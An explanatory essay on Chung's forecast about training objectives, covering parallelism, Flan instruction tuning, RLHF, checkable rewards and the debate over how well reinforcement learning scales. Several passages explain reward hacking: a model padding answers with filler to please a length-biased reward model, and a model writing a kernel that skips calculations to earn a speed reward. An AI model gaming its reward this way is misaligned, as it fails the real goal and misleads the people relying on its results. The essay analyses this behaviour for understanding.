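PaLM's 540 billion parameters take up about 1,080 gigabytes at two bytes each, so engineers have to divide the matrix multiplications among many chips. Suppose a table X has two training examples, (1, 2) and (3, 4), as its rows, and a table of parameters W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product XW has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Two machines can share the work of computing it in several ways.

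| Split | Machine 1 computes | Machine 2 computes | Exchange needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: one example each, with all of W | 19, 22 | 43, 50 | None |
| Model, by columns: both examples, with one column of W each | 19, 43 | 22, 50 | None |
| Model, by rows: one row of W each, with the matching column of X | 5, 6, 15, 18 | 14, 16, 28, 32 | Add the four pairs |

Only the two model splits save memory, and engineers can combine them to reduce traffic between machines. After a split by columns, machine 1 holds 19 and 43, one column of the result. If the next multiplication uses a split by rows, that column is the input machine 1 needs, so two multiplications require only one exchange.

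Chung thought the bottleneck was the objective. The model learns the same thing however engineers divide the work, because the objective stays the same. He also doubted that a better design than the Transformer would matter much. In his Stanford lecture with Wei, he recalled testing about 60 modifications to the Transformer with colleagues and finding little difference between them, though he allowed that the result might be different now.

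### One correct answer

For a prompt x and a reference answer y with T tokens, the maximum likelihood loss is

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)].

Each term is the loss on one token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reference answer. Instruction fine-tuning minimises this sum over many prompts and answers.

Chung's 2022 paper did this on a large scale. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the training data covered 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, scored 9.4 percentage points higher on average than PaLM of the same size (540 billion parameters).

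*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper that Chung co-wrote, measured how much adding more tasks helped. It reported results for five sizes of Google's T5 model, trained on random selections ranging from eight tasks to the whole collection. On tasks that were in the training data, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 800 tasks to 1,600 helps only as much as going from 100 to 200.

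Longpre and colleagues also added variety by reversing some tasks, for example by giving the model an answer and asking for the question. Without the reversed tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 41.7% on MMLU instead of 50.3%. With the full recipe, it scored slightly higher than another instruction-tuned model, which had 175 billion parameters and scored 49.1%.

Chung thought the maximum likelihood loss would limit further scaling. He told the Stanford students that it treats the reference answer as right and everything else as wrong, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. *Human-AI Alignment*, a set of course slides by Gulcehre, contrasts the question "2 + 3?", which has one correct answer, with a request for a letter from Santa Claus gently telling a five-year-old that Santa isn't real, which has many.

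Suppose a model can answer the request with two equally good letters, A and B, which each have a probability of 0.4, or a bad letter, C, which has a probability of 0.2. The reference answer is A. The usual training update raises A's score and lowers the other scores in proportion to the letters' probabilities. With a step size of 1, A's probability rises to 0.63, B's falls to 0.23 and C's falls to 0.14, so the good letter B loses almost three times as much probability as the bad letter C.

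This does less damage over a whole dataset than a single example suggests. If half the references were A and half were B, the loss would be lowest when the model gave each a probability of 0.5. A model trained with maximum likelihood can therefore learn that a request has several answers, but not which are better. If a third of the references were the bad letter, the model would learn to write it a third of the time. Gulcehre similarly says of imitation in general that the student can't do better than the teacher.

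Longpre and colleagues were more hopeful about instruction fine-tuning than Chung was in the lecture. They noted that it could improve answers to open-ended requests without any human ratings. They also noted that training on human feedback had made models worse at many traditional language tasks. They left open how far researchers could get without that feedback.

### Learning from comparisons

Someone who can't write the ideal Santa letter may still be able to say which of two letters is better, and RLHF relies on such judgements. If r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

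P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. If the model scores a one point above b and the person chose a, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose b, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores closer together.

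The reward model therefore still learns by maximum likelihood, but from a different question. "Which of these two is better?" has a single answer more often than "what is the best letter?" does. The formula also assumes that preferences are not circular. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can fit all three choices. *Alignment and RL for LLMs* (Gulcehre and Cevher, 2025) lists such circular preferences among the weaknesses of methods that use this formula.

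When researchers train the language model on these scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes a version that maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, where researchers choose β. For a single answer, the drift is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become.

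Chung's example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to write longer answers, shows why training needs the penalty and why the penalty may fail. Suppose people often preferred longer answers because these contained more information, and the reward model learned to add 0.01 points per word. Padding an answer with 200 uninformative words would add 2 points. If training made the padded answer 20 times more probable, its drift would be ln 20, or about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.3, so padding would still increase the total reward. With β at 1, the penalty would be 3, which would outweigh the gain from padding but also block many real improvements.

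*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) says that reward hacking occurs when pursuing a proxy for the real goal takes a system outside the range of behaviour where the proxy is reliable, and makes the system worse at the real goal. Length fits this definition because it may be a fair sign of quality among ordinary answers but a poor one among answers that a model has padded.

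At Stanford, Chung said RLHF was "not really that scalable" but had shown that one trained model could serve as the objective for another. His forecast was about that general idea, so problems with RLHF alone don't refute it.

### Why fewer assumptions should win

In the Stanford lecture, Chung explained the reasoning behind the forecast, which he took from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Chung summarised 70 years of AI research as a move towards more general methods with weaker assumptions (which he called structure, or inductive biases), combined with more data and compute. In his account, the falling price of compute drove this move. He read a chart of Sutton's as showing that the same money buys ten times as much compute every five years.

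Chung sketched how the best method depends on the amount of compute. A method with a lot of built-in structure does well when compute is scarce, because the model has less to learn. With more compute it levels off, because the structure also limits what the model can learn. A more general method starts badly and then overtakes it. The method that will win in the long run almost always looks worse at first, which is another reason for his advice to say "not yet".

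Chung said that some amount of structure works best for any given level of compute, data and algorithms. A method with less structure might need more compute than anyone has, and "we cannot indefinitely wait for the most general case". He said researchers should add the structure they need and remember to remove it later. He thought they were bad at removing it because, unlike a clever addition, a removal doesn't earn a published paper.

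Chung drew an example from his own work on instruction fine-tuning. His team spent almost all its time on PaLM and only three days on T5, yet T5 improved much more. T5 uses separate parameters to read the input and to write the answer, while PaLM uses the same ones for both. Chung guessed that T5's design happened to suit the training data, which paired long inputs with short answers because academics find long answers hard to grade. He thought the separation made little sense in a chat, where each answer becomes part of the next input.

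He saw maximum likelihood the same way. It was a useful assumption when most tasks had one correct answer, but it would become a restriction once people wanted poems and conversations. He said a learned reward has "a lot less structure".

That comparison is hard to test because Chung had no measure of structure. A student at Stanford suggested that sharing parameters, as PaLM does, could count as more structure instead of less, and Chung agreed that the matter was somewhat subjective. A reward model is also hard to classify, because it drops the assumption of a single correct answer but adds the assumption that one number can rank all answers. Someone who decides which method had less structure after seeing which one won can always conclude that the less structured method won.

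Another student asked whether compute would keep getting cheaper if Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was ending. Chung replied that available compute mattered more than the number of transistors, and suggested building a settled model design directly into chips. He also named energy as a possible future bottleneck. Half-joking, he added that machines would eventually be better than people at designing chips. In his 2025 talk, he made a broader version of that point seriously, arguing that science was becoming more complex while human intelligence stayed about the same, and that AI researchers working around the clock could remove this limit.

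### What replaced maximum likelihood

Reinforcement learning did become central, as Chung had forecast. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and published charts showing that o1's scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Chung worked on o1, so he helped bring about the change himself, but other companies soon adopted the approach too.

However, the reward differed from the one he had proposed. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularised training in which a program checks the model's answers to determine the reward. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and runs tests on the solution to a coding problem. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in this reasoning training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking at large scale.

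This supports Chung's criticism of maximum likelihood more than his proposed replacement. To teach a model 12 × 13 by maximum likelihood, someone has to supply a worked solution, and the model learns to copy its steps. A checker needs only the answer, 156, so the model can use any method that reaches it. But people wrote the checking rule instead of having a model learn it. For mathematics and code, researchers made more progress with a simple fixed objective than with a learned one.

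Chung's argument was mainly about requests that no simple program can check, and people still use learned rewards for those. Lambert lists chat style as the typical use of RLHF and mathematical reasoning as the typical use of checkable rewards. He said in March 2026 that work on human preferences was continuing, but more slowly and with less industry attention. Much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI models.

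Checkable rewards have not ended reward hacking either, because a model can exploit a test just as it can exploit a reward model. Han (2026), in *Special topics in Kernels, RL, Reward Hacking in Agents*, discusses cheating in attempts to speed up kernels, the small programs that do basic calculations on a graphics chip. If the reward is the measured speed, a model could earn it by writing a kernel that skips part of the calculation, unless the tests also catch the wrong result. Writing a good checker then requires formalising correct behaviour, which Chung had hoped to avoid.

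### How well does reinforcement learning scale?

A new objective removes a bottleneck only if more compute keeps improving the results. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning scales poorly. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from giving the model 100 times as much compute when it answers.

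He based this on OpenAI's published charts. On a difficult high-school mathematics competition, letting o1 use 100 times as much compute per problem raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points when the compute was spent per problem and 16 or 17 when it was spent on reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning needed about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain.

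One likely reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, a model may write 10,000 tokens and receive one bit of information, whereas in pre-training it receives a correction at every token.

Ord argued that this inefficiency had not mattered much because developers started out spending so little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, making reinforcement learning ten times larger again makes the total 5.5 times as large. He expected most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

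Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote *How persistent is the inference cost burden* as a reply to Ord. The group accepts that using more compute on each answer is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve, but points out that reinforcement learning can also let models solve tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have solved before. It adds that there is little data on scaling, that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and its successor o3, and that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly.

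More data have appeared since o1, but they don't settle how far the trend continues. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to results from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of computing. In its simplest form, such a curve has a starting score, a ceiling and a midpoint. For example, a model with a starting score of 20% and a ceiling of 80% would reach 50% at the midpoint, about 75% with ten times that compute, and only 79% with a hundred times.

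*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Forecasts from either were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute, but less reliable for coding and planning. Ord's estimate covers a 10,000-fold increase, so it is best read as a rough description of o1 and o3. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained it with reinforcement learning for about 28 days on 224 chips, and its scores were still rising when they had to stop.

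Pre-training remains the base for all of this and still uses maximum likelihood. Lambert puts typical training sets at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and in 2026 he still counted pre-training among the places where developers can add compute. Ord was more pessimistic in 2025, writing in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that there had been little progress in scaling up pre-training since GPT-4, and that OpenAI had quietly retired GPT-4.5 after using about ten times as much compute on it.

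A slowdown of that kind would fit Chung's forecast, but it would not show that the objective caused it. Ord imagines a model that trains on Wikipedia and an endless supply of new nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it got better at nursery rhymes, while its useful abilities barely changed. The cause could be that the objective rewards the wrong thing, or that the data contains too little worth learning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare different objectives using the same data and compute.
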